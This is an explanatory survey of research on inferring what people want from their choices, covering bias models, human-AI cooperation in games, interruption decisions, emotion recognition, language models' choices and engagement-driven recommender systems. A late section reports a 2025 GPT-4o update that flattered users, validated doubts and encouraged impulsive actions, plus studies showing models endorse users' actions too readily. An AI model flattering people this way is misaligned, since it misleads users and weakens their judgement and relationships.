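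A case with a single feature shows why. Under the noisy choice rule with λ = 1, someone whose preference for A over B has a strength of 1 picks A 73 per cent of the time and B 27 per cent, a difference of 0.46. At a strength of 4, the difference is 0.96. The network can only multiply the difference by a fixed number, so if that number is right for the milder preference, the network will estimate the stronger one at about 2.1 instead of 4.

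Sun and colleagues overstate the problem when they describe this as a fundamental limit of yes-or-no comparisons. In their set-up, where values are a weighted sum of known features, a standard statistical method (logistic regression) would recover the weights from enough comparisons, so the limit lies in the simple network, which cannot decode the information. They report that adding response times removes the error in theory and improves results on simulated and real human data. Response times may well help when comparisons are scarce, if a quick answer means a strong preference. But that is another assumption about the planner, and it could lead a system to mistake urges for strong preferences. For example, a woman who reaches for her phone without thinking would seem to want it very much.

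All of these methods give each outcome a single value in a given situation, so none could represent someone who truly preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. There is little evidence that people often have such preferences, so this is probably a smaller problem than getting the planner wrong.

### When a bias gives values away

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's choices can reveal more about what she wants than a perfectly rational person's, provided that the system has an accurate model of her bias.

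The woman with the phone shows how. Suppose an hour's scrolling is worth s to her, and the system knows that she values an hour of sleep at 8 and that her β is 0.7. Her plan at dinner shows that s is below 8, and her failure to keep to it shows that s is above 0.7 × 8 = 5.6. If she were unbiased and went to sleep at eleven as planned, the system would learn only that s was below 8, and it might be 7 or almost zero. Because she lapsed, the system can tell that she finds the phone quite enjoyable, though not worth the lost sleep.

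Chan and colleagues simulated a driver who has to merge into a lane. A driver who plans well ahead merges in much the same way whether or not she likes speed, so a system learns almost nothing about her from watching. A short-sighted driver swerves off the road to overtake if she likes speed enough, and otherwise merges normally. The short-sighted driver's behaviour removed about half of the uncertainty about which of four sets of values she had, while the far-sighted driver's removed 0.3 per cent.

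Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always takes the better option shows which she prefers but not by how much. Under the noisy choice rule, choosing it 95 per cent of the time indicates a stronger preference than choosing it 60 per cent of the time. Chan and colleagues prove that in some cases noisy behaviour reveals a person's values completely when perfect behaviour would reveal nothing about them. In small random decision problems, nearly every bias they tried was more informative than perfect planning at some strength, but less informative at many others, particularly at the extremes.

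### What a wrong model costs

The same arithmetic can give wrong answers if the system starts with the wrong β. If it assumed that the woman's β was 0.9, it would conclude from her lapse that s was above 7.2, which rules out the true value of 6. If it assumed that she had no present bias, it would infer from her choice at dinner that s was below 8 and from her choice at eleven o'clock that s was above 8, and it would have to treat one of those choices as a mistake.

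Shah and colleagues give an example of a system assuming the wrong bias. A student expects a paper to take two weeks and starts a month early, but still misses the deadline after several late nights because she underestimated the work. A system that attributed her behaviour to a preference for immediate rewards might conclude that she enjoys writing at night, and delete her draft so that she can write it again.

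Chan and colleagues measured how much worse a system's inferences become when it treats simulated people with various biases as merely noisy. The inferences could be worse than the assumptions the system started with. On one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because she cannot see far enough to notice a larger one. The system infers that she likes the small reward nearly as much as the large one.

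The way each study set the noise level may partly explain why this result seems to conflict with the finding that a noisy model can help even when people are biased. Ghosal and colleagues estimated how noisy people were, whereas Chan and colleagues fixed λ at 10, a high value that leaves little room for slips. Some of the damage may therefore come from assuming too few slips, which Ghosal and colleagues found more harmful than assuming too many. Even with an estimated noise level, inference usually fell well short of what a correct model of the bias achieved.

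A model of someone's bias can be useful without being exact. In many of Chan and colleagues' simulations, a system that knew the kind of bias but not its strength still did much better than one that treated the bias as random noise. So did a system that knew a person was short-sighted but used the wrong formula for it. Knowing that the woman is present-biased could therefore help even if nobody knows her β. But each simulated person had only one bias. Someone who is hungry, tired and short of time may have several at once, and these biases may change before the system has identified any of them.

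### Does ordinary knowledge fill the gap?

Every method here assumes something about the planner or the values. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a mistake. A designer can treat the office worker's hunger as part of her values or as part of her planner, and both models will predict the same purchases.

One reply is that people work out what others want from inconsistent choices all the time. Nobody who knew the woman with the phone would suppose that she hated everything she did. Shah and colleagues similarly assume that a person's actions are at least reasonable ways of getting what she wants, which rules out the contrary planner. Evans and colleagues go further and treat people as experts on one another's preferences, at least in simple and familiar situations.

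Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations and that no one could have learned from observation alone. Their result is less alarming in practice because a designer can build in the assumption that people mostly pursue what they value, which rules out the strangest explanations.

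Common sense helps much less in choosing between the remaining explanations. Some people would say that the woman with the phone is weak-willed, others that she likes scrolling more than she admits. The 50 people who judged the diner split almost evenly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Even people's judgements of their own values can depend on the order of the questions.

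Observing a person's reasoning as well as their choices might settle some cases. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a very strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think her cards will win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and think from his confident manner that his hand is even better. She makes the same choice either way, but her reasoning differs, and someone who could read it would know what she wanted. But they would need to know what each part of the reasoning stands for. Brain scans have not made that easy, since researchers have interpreted activity in the ventral striatum both as a sign of impulsiveness, which would belong to the planner, and as a record of what the person values.

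A system could also use what people say and write to learn how they usually interpret one another. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns only what one can infer from a person's behaviour without assumptions about her planner. But the designers would still have to decide that these interpretations are a good guide to what someone values. They would also have to choose whose interpretation to follow if the woman's friends call her weak-willed and she says she was enjoying herself.

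## How well do formal systems predict people and fit in with them?

A system may be able to predict what someone will do without knowing what she values, and that can be enough to work with her. Predictions and teamwork are also easier to test than guesses about values, because researchers can compare them with what people do. Some of the clearest tests are games in which a program and a person must cooperate.

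### Partners who expect perfection

Many of the strongest game-playing programs learned by *self-play*, playing a huge number of games against copies of themselves. This also prepares a program to compete against people, because an opponent's mistakes can only help it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, argued that cooperation is different because a partner's mistakes can hurt the program. In their example, a program moves first and a person second. Against an opponent, the program picks the branch that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 if the person makes a mistake. With a partner, it picks the branch where the two can reach 8 together, but if the person makes a mistake, they get 1, the worst result in the game.

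They tested this in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it in a dish and serve it for 20 points. Some agents learned by self-play and others by playing within a population of programs. To train a third kind, the researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained the agent to score as highly as possible with the network as its partner.

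Sixty people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitation beat both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically reliable (p = 0.01 against self-play), but smaller than in simulation. In some kitchens, a person and this agent also outscored two people playing together.

The self-play agents' habits help explain the gap. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they usually behaved as if traffic could go in only one direction, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of the two pots, and waited for soup from it while the person filled the other.

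Imitating people had its own problems. In two kitchens the imitation was a poor model of how people played, and the agent trained with it gained less. A separate planning program got stuck in loops when it relied on one imitation but played with a slightly different one. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitations with recordings of people and found that the imitations missed some of the ways people divided the work. A high score with simulated people is therefore weak evidence that an agent will work well with real ones.

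### Strong moves that nobody else understands

Conventions cause similar trouble in *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players compete for territory. In the version most of these researchers use, players can communicate only through their moves. Everyone moves at once, and a player who orders a unit to support an attack must name the exact move the attacker makes. Two players may both gain from attacking a third, but if each expects the other to lead the attack, it fails.

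*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes DORA, an agent that learned entirely by self-play. In a two-player version of Diplomacy, it averaged 78 per cent of the score, after a correction for luck, over 26 games against top human players who had been free to practise against it first.

DORA is a program that learned to play Diplomacy, a seven-player game, without human data. When DipNet, an older program that had learned by imitating people, played against six copies of DORA, it scored 0.0 per cent, compared with an equal share of 14.3 per cent. But when a single DORA played against six copies of an older program, it did slightly worse than earlier agents that had used human data. DORA had learned a strong way to play that depended on the others playing the same way.

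Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, tied an agent's play to human habits. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's expected reward, which grows as its moves become less like those of a network that imitates people. A number c sets the size of the penalty. If the calculation runs for long enough, the chance of each move is proportional to

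(how often people make that move) × exp(value of the move / c).

If people made every move equally often, this would be the noisy choice rule with λ = 1/c. Suppose they choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, although B is worth one unit more:

| c | Chance of playing B |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 11% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 94% |

The agent, called Diplodocus, modelled the other players with a range of values of c but chose its own moves with a low one. It could therefore predict that people would follow their habits, without assuming those habits were rational, while it searched for better moves for itself.

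In a tournament of 200 games, each game had one program and six anonymous people. The 62 people who took part ranged from beginners to experts. Two versions of Diplodocus had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they ranked first and third on a rating that accounted for their opponents. The comparison with DORA is indirect because DORA's weakness in the seven-player game appeared when it played with other programs, not people.

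### New kitchens and clumsy partners

Carroll and colleagues had considered another explanation for their result. The model that imitated people behaved erratically, so training with it might simply have prepared the agent for more situations. They suggested training a single agent on many kitchens, which might force it to learn more general ways of cooperating.

Jha and colleagues (2025) found that self-play across many kitchens could produce agents that cooperated well with people, according to *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026). Zhang and colleagues varied the partners too. They trained several agents by self-play in randomly generated kitchens and kept copies from early, middle and late in training, so that some were clumsy. A new agent then learned to cooperate with all of these copies. It also had to predict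 what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which is hard to do without anticipating the partner's next move.

In the test, 73 people played a short game with each of six kinds of agent, in random order. The new agent had the highest average score in both test kitchens, and people rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. It had never trained in those kitchens, although four of the other five agents had trained specifically in them.

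The agent also adjusted to its partner's skill. In one situation, the nearer pot needed two more onions and the farther pot needed one. With a skilled partner, the agent used the nearer pot and left the partner to finish it. With a clumsy partner, it went to the farther pot, so that at least one soup would start cooking. Its estimates of real people's skill loosely matched how experienced they said they were.

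These results suggest that an agent can fit in with people without learning from human data. They do not show that human data is useless, because none of the six agents had trained with an imitation of people. Both cooks also wanted the same thing throughout, and an agent that adapts to how well a person cooks may still have no way to represent a change in that person's goal, such as no longer wanting to make soup.

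People also adapt to agents. Carroll and colleagues saw people learn where a self-play agent would walk and keep out of its way. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played *Overcooked* with an AI partner tended to deliver the dishes and leave the onions to the AI, although this made no observable difference to the team's performance. It's impossible to tell from a team's score alone which partner adapted.

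### When to act, ask or wait

An assistant that works with someone all day also has to decide when to step in. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, treated this as an expected-utility problem in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His program LookOut read a person's email and could offer to schedule a meeting. It estimated the probability that the person wanted help and weighed the benefit of helping against the harm of an unwanted interruption.

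Suppose help is worth 10 if the person wants it and costs 10 if she doesn't, and waiting is worth nothing either way. The expected utility of acting is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10,

so the program should act if p is above 50 per cent. If she is busy and unwanted help would cost her 30, the expected utility is 40p − 30, and p has to be above 75 per cent. In general, the bar is the cost of unwanted help divided by the sum of that cost and the benefit of wanted help.

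The program can also ask. Suppose a question is worth 8 when she wants help, because it causes a slight delay. When she doesn't want help, it costs 2 if she is free and 6 if she is busy. The best action then depends on p as follows:

| Her state | Wait | Ask | Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Below 20% | 20% to 80% | Above 80% |
| Busy | Below 43% | 43% to 92% | Above 92% |

If there is a 30 per cent chance that a user wants help, LookOut should ask her when she is free and leave her alone when she is busy. Horvitz also studied how long the program should wait before offering help. People reading longer messages generally wanted it to wait longer.

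This system optimises with one fixed ranking, yet it treats the same person differently from one hour to the next because the outcomes it ranks include her state, as the runner's included his thirst. In Beaudoin and Sloman's theory, a mind raises its own threshold for interruptions when it is doing something important, while Horvitz's rule lets an assistant raise the threshold on someone else's behalf.

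But the assistant has to know what state she is in. Suppose she is busy half the time, the chance that she wants help is 60 per cent whether she is free or busy, and the assistant can only act or wait. Acting is worth 2 when she is free and −6 when she is busy. If the assistant can't tell which she is, acting is worth −2 on average, so it should never act. If it always knew, it would act only when she was free and gain an average of 1 per occasion.

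Now give it a detector that is right with probability a, whichever state she is in. When the detector indicates that she is free, acting is worth

2a − 6(1 − a) = 8a − 6,

which is positive only if a is above 75 per cent. A detector that is right 70 per cent of the time would be better than guessing, but it would be useless for this decision.

### Reading a state from a face or a message

That standard is hard to meet by looking at faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, found that people scowl when angry or smile when happy more often than chance would predict, but not reliably enough for an observer to infer the emotion from the face alone. Barrett has estimated that about 30 per cent of angry people scowl. People also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration, and expressions vary with culture and situation.

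Suppose an office worker is angry 10 per cent of the time, and scowls 30 per cent of the time when angry and 10 per cent when not. In 1,000 randomly chosen moments, she would scowl 30 times in anger and 90 times for other reasons. A system that treated every scowl as anger would be wrong about three scowls in four and would miss 70 of the 100 angry moments. Information about what had just happened to her, or how often she normally scowls, could help a good deal.

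High scores on collections of photographs do not solve the problem, because the labels usually record what somebody thought the face expressed. In AffectNet, a large collection published in 2017, two annotators agreed on about 61 per cent of the images they both labelled. A system that matched those labels perfectly would reproduce the annotators' judgements, which may differ from what the people in the photographs felt.

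Labeling emotions in text poses a similar problem. In 2020 Google researchers released GoEmotions, a set of 58,000 Reddit comments that people had sorted into 27 emotions and a neutral category. The researchers' BERT model, an early language model, had an average F1 score of 0.46, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the correct labels that it finds.

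Newer models do far better on written tests of emotional intelligence. In 2025, Schlegel and colleagues gave five such tests to six systems, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The systems averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for people in earlier studies. These tests describe a situation and ask what someone probably feels or should do about it. High scores therefore show extensive knowledge of emotions, but an assistant deciding whether to interrupt also has to work out what the situation is.

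Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) make a similar objection in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI*. They argue that people show emotion through words, tone of voice, timing and movement, and that emotions develop over a conversation. A text-only test therefore measures skill with emotional language, and a single question can't show whether a system would notice someone growing more upset. The AI company Inflection AI funded the paper, but the objection doesn't depend on the funding.

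### Spock's forecast

In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (2024), Ryan Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3 to predict people's choices between gambles. The predictions were closer to what an expected-value calculation would recommend than to what people had chosen. Spock made the same mistake when he expected his attackers to see that they were outmatched. The models made it even though they had learned from vast amounts of writing by people who were often unreasonable.

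People often make the same mistake about each other. When the models and human participants used somebody's choices to infer what she wanted, their answers were highly correlated. The models may have learned the way people explain decisions, which tends to make those decisions sound more reasonable than they were. This could make a model good at predicting how an observer would judge someone but poor at predicting what that person will do.

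Training on people's actual choices is an obvious remedy. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 70B further on data from 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of participants who were not in its training data better than established psychological models did in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task.

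Critics have questioned whether Centaur captures how people think. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, whereas people usually manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to give one fixed answer. Centaur often still predicted the original participants' choices, which suggests that it relied more on patterns in the answers than on the instructions.

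A system may be able to predict people's choices without representing their reasons. If someone has picked the left-hand option nine times, her tenth choice is fairly easy to guess without knowing what the options are. But when something changes, a system that has learned her habits without the reasons for them can't predict which habits will last.

In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) found this kind of gap between choices and reasons when models made their own choices. They tested 12 models with questions from a set of 140,000. Each question offered a choice between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A typical pair of cues presented the purchase as a treat or as a routine replacement. In the theory of human choice they used, a person in the mood for a treat cares more about quality and less about price.

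All 12 models, including GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek v4 Pro, chose the expensive product more often when the cue suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often. Sun and colleagues then varied prices and quality slightly to see what had changed. They could do this for every model except GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 26 per cent of the combinations of model and cue showed both predicted changes, close to the 25 per cent expected by chance.

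A model might correctly predict that people will buy fancy jam as a treat and still be wrong about how many will buy it after the price goes up. Sun and colleagues concluded that the models decide differently from people. But they compared the models with a theory and earlier studies of people, so some of the mismatch could come from errors in the theory.

### Are language models "purely logical"?

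Some language models come close to making optimal choices in gambling games. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on the Iowa gambling task. All five favoured the good decks more than the 120 human participants did. The researchers reworded the task and changed its payoffs to make it harder to answer from memory, but a model might still have recognised such a famous experiment.

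The models differed more in another game, where a coin is hidden in one of ten red or blue boxes and the player stakes points on the colour of that box. People staked little when the split between colours was six to four and much more when it was nine to one. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini staked about 90 per cent of what they could whatever the split, while Gemini 1.5 Pro usually staked less than 30 per cent and scored worse than people.

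A player who cares only about the average number of points should bet the maximum every time. Even when the colours are split six to four, each point staked on the more common colour gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average. Li and colleagues describe the models' betting as rigid, but by this standard DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini were nearly optimal. The human pattern makes sense for someone who also minds losing.

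Wording can change a model's attitude to risk, however. Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 a choice between a safe option and two riskier ones with the same expected value. He described each situation once as a chance to gain something and once as a threat of losing something. These are the percentages of answers, across all the models, that chose the safe option:

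| Situation | Described as a gain | Described as a loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Championship match | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

People tend to take more risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain. The models did this in the championship and the border dispute, but did the opposite in the career choice. Some of the shift in the championship may be sensible, since the team was level in one version and 15 points behind in the other, and a coach who is losing badly has good reason to gamble. That can't explain all the results. When Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same choices in purely mathematical form, the effect of framing disappeared.

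Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be more consistent. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) cites a study in which larger and more recent models had more consistent preferences. But it also cites evidence that language models are easier to nudge than people and discount future rewards more steeply. Sun and colleagues found that neither a larger model nor step-by-step reasoning reliably made choices less sensitive to context.

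An inconsistent model might still have a single ranking and make random slips. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this with seven publicly downloadable models. The models repeatedly compared cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes by how funny they are, and people by which of them a runaway car should hit. Under the noisy choice rule, a model that usually picks A over B and B over C should pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those two choices.

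In nearly every case, the models broke this condition too often for random slips around one ranking to explain it, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. For example, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each consistent, much as the adviser ranked meeting places differently depending on where she had been teaching. They think these rankings may come from training on text by many authors and feedback from many raters. They estimated that DeepSeek-R1 14B used nearly five rankings on the runaway car. But in eight of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ranking was enough once they allowed for some answers being coin tosses. Unequal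 noise of the kind Loomes and Pogrebna described for bets could also break the condition, even if a model had only one ranking.

Either way, "purely logical" is a poor description of these models. If Chawla and colleagues are right, the same model may give a different ranking when asked the same question again, and someone who asks only once can't tell whether it would.

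## What happens when a system serves what people choose in the moment?

A video app can become very good at predicting what someone will watch next without learning whether she is glad to have watched it. Most platforms judge their choices by *engagement*, meaning what people click on, reply to or spend time on. They treat engagement as a sign of what people want, which is a form of revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and kindly refills it. The guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away, although refilling it would have been fine if it had held salad.

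The host in this story means well. Kleinberg and colleagues likewise assume a platform run only for its users' benefit, to show that problems can arise even without a conflict over profit.

### One more video

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a user has an impulsive part and a reflective part. After each item, the impulsive part goes straight on to the next one with probability p, whatever the reflective part wants. They call p the *moreishness* of the content. The reflective part gets an average value v from each item while it stays interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which would have been worth W. The reflective part decides whether to open the app, and can leave after any item when the impulsive part doesn't go straight on to the next.

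She always gets one useful item, gets a second with probability q, a third with probability q², and so on. The expected number of useful items is therefore

1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q).

Once she has had enough, the impulsive part may still keep her there. She sees at least one unwanted item with probability p, at least two with probability p², and so on, which adds up to p/(1 − p). Unwanted items give her nothing and still cost W each, so

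expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, she can expect five useful items, each with a net value of 1 to her.

| p | Unwanted items | Length of session | Net benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

If a platform gradually made its content more moreish, her sessions would double from five items to ten, and then she would stop using the platform. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can change only p, how moreish the content is, the value that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit. They suggest this is why people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users.

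The user in this model knows how easily she gets hooked, like the sophisticated procrastinator who foresaw her own delays. A naive user would expect to leave as soon as she had seen enough. If p were 0.9, this naive user would open the app expecting to gain 5 but would lose 4 on average, and she might do the same the next day. The model also counts only the reflective part's benefit as real, and not everyone would accept that assumption.

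### What the length of a session hides

Nine items at p = 0.8 are worth 1 to her. An app with p = 0 and q = 8/9 would also average nine items per session, but those items would be worth 9 to her. A platform that measures only session length can't tell the two apps apart.

Better content is often more moreish too. Suppose each item's value rises with its moreishness, so that v = 2 + p, and everything else stays the same. The user does best when p is about 0.55, with sessions of 6.2 items and a net benefit of 6.5. Up to that point, the user's net benefit rises as sessions get longer. But a platform that maximised engagement would raise p to about 0.9, where sessions last 14.5 items and the net benefit is zero.

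The model can also be used to judge when adding breaks to a feed would help. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item of little value that neither hooks the user nor satisfies her interest. Suppose one item in ten is a break that has a value of 0 and takes as long as any other item. In the app with a p of 0.8, this shortens the average session from 9 items to 8.1 and raises the net benefit from 1 to about 1.9. In the app with a p of 0, the same breaks lower the benefit from 5 to 4.4, because they interrupt someone who wanted to be there.

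### Teaching the system by refusing

A user might try to train the system by ignoring what she doesn't want. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how far ahead she must plan for this to be worthwhile. In this version of the model, her reflective part decides whether to accept a recommendation, and her impulsive part determines how long she stays. The system is designed to keep her as long as possible, and it learns what kind of user she is from what she accepts.

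One of Shirali's examples is someone who opens a music service while working. Suppose calm music is worth 10 to her each time, and songs by her favourite singer are worth 8 because they distract her. She listens to the singer for longer, so the system recommends the singer. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time, but the system switches to calm music from then on. With a discount factor of δ for each recommendation, accepting the singer every time is worth 8/(1 − δ), and refusing once is worth 10δ/(1 − δ). Refusing is better only if δ is above 0.8.

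Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead she takes into account. It has to be longer than

(value of the better item) / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item),

which is 5 here. If the singer's songs were worth 9.5, it would have to be longer than 20. Users who look less far ahead accept the tempting item every time, and so end up serving the system's goal. The condition matters when most other users want the singer. If enough people shared her taste for calm music at work, the system would start with it.

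A button for showing disinterest can help, even if pressing it is a small nuisance, but it helps less with more absorbing content. If she listens to the singer twice as long as to calm music, she can press the button and still accept the singer nearly half the time without making the singer the more profitable recommendation. If the nuisance of pressing the button counts as 1, the horizon she needs falls from 5 to 3.5. If the singer held her attention ten times as long, she could accept the singer only about a tenth of the time, and even a button that was half as much of a nuisance would reduce the horizon only to 4.85.

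These results are purely theoretical. Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, and that the system has already learned how each type of user behaves. A real user might press the button many times before anything changed.

### How much social media use do people regret?

Field evidence suggests that unwanted use is common but varies a lot. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults. An app on participants' phones recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

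For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. These participants reduced it by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still spending 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that some of the use was habit. The two-part model leaves out habit, because the user in it is equally easy to hook every day.

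Other participants received an optional feature for setting daily time limits on each app. In this group, 89 per cent used the feature, and average app use fell by 22 minutes a day. They were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks, which they would have had no reason to do if they were content with all the time they spent on the apps.

Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that self-control problems caused 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure was under 10 minutes for 22 per cent of participants and over 100 minutes for 13 per cent. These estimates are less direct than the measured reductions because nobody has observed the same people without self-control problems. The researchers had also helped participants set limits to match their own stated ideal use, and they acknowledge that offering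 the feature alone would probably have had less effect. Adjusting the sample to resemble the American population, however, raised the estimate.

Cutting back had little effect on overall well-being, which rose by 0.09 standard deviations among those who received payments and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 among those with the limits. Most of the gain came from better concentration, with no reliable change in happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The reductions lasted only a few weeks, so we can infer little from them about the effects of years of use.

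### Angry tweets

Platforms measure more than time. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and lingering on it for two minutes. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets this system would have shown each of 806 users in February 2023, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They then showed each user both sets in random order and asked about each tweet.

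The ranking system showed users angrier tweets than they would otherwise have seen from the accounts they followed, so their choice of accounts alone does not explain the difference. The tweets it selected expressed more anger by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 when Milli and colleagues considered only political tweets. They also expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents and left readers feeling worse about those opponents.

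When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, users rated the political tweets the system selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking. Engagement seems to be a particularly poor guide to what people say they want when the content makes them angry.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side and criticism of the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. The simulation had only about 20 tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so the feed might have been better if more tweets from civil opponents had been available. Still, even on reflection,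 people may prefer a comfortable feed to an informative one.

### The update that agreed too much

A thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a post, but people still give it in the moment. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later because it had made the model too agreeable. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, published that May, the company said the model had flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

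OpenAI said that several changes that had each looked useful alone had probably caused the problem together. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting agreeableness.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings give them 4 and 9. If the ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.4. Training would then push the model towards flattery, although neither signal's scores had changed.

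The tests before release did not stop the update, because its scores on standard evaluations looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results, and none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured agreeableness. This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the company did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so nobody outside can say how much the ratings contributed.

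The problem went beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Participants who received agreeable answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. But they rated these answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the model again. A developer who relied on those ratings would therefore have chosen the more agreeable model.

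OpenAI has since started to measure agreeableness directly. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that agreeable answers were 69 per cent less common than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75 per cent less common among paying users. These are the company's own preliminary figures, but they suggest that developers can reduce the behaviour once they test for it.

### Choosing who listens

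When people want to talk about something upsetting, whether they choose an AI today may affect what they choose next time. Shi, Fang and colleagues tested this in two experiments with 1,701 people (*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, 2026). Participants recalled a recent emotional experience and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or with another participant they didn't know. About two-thirds chose the AI. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one or the other and told them which it was. Each text conversation lasted five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second.

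People who chose to talk to the AI and did so rated the conversation more highly than any other group. People who wanted a person but got the AI were somewhat more satisfied than those who talked to a person, but otherwise their ratings were generally no higher. Among those who talked to a person, having chosen one made no reliable difference. A language model scored the AI's replies as equally empathic whether or not the participant had chosen the AI. This suggests that choosing the AI changed how people experienced its replies more than it changed the replies themselves.

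Afterwards, participants said whom they would choose for a future emotional experience:

| Talked to | People in the analysis | Had chosen the AI beforehand | Would choose the AI next time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI | 529 | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Another person | 415 | 62.2% | 45.5% |

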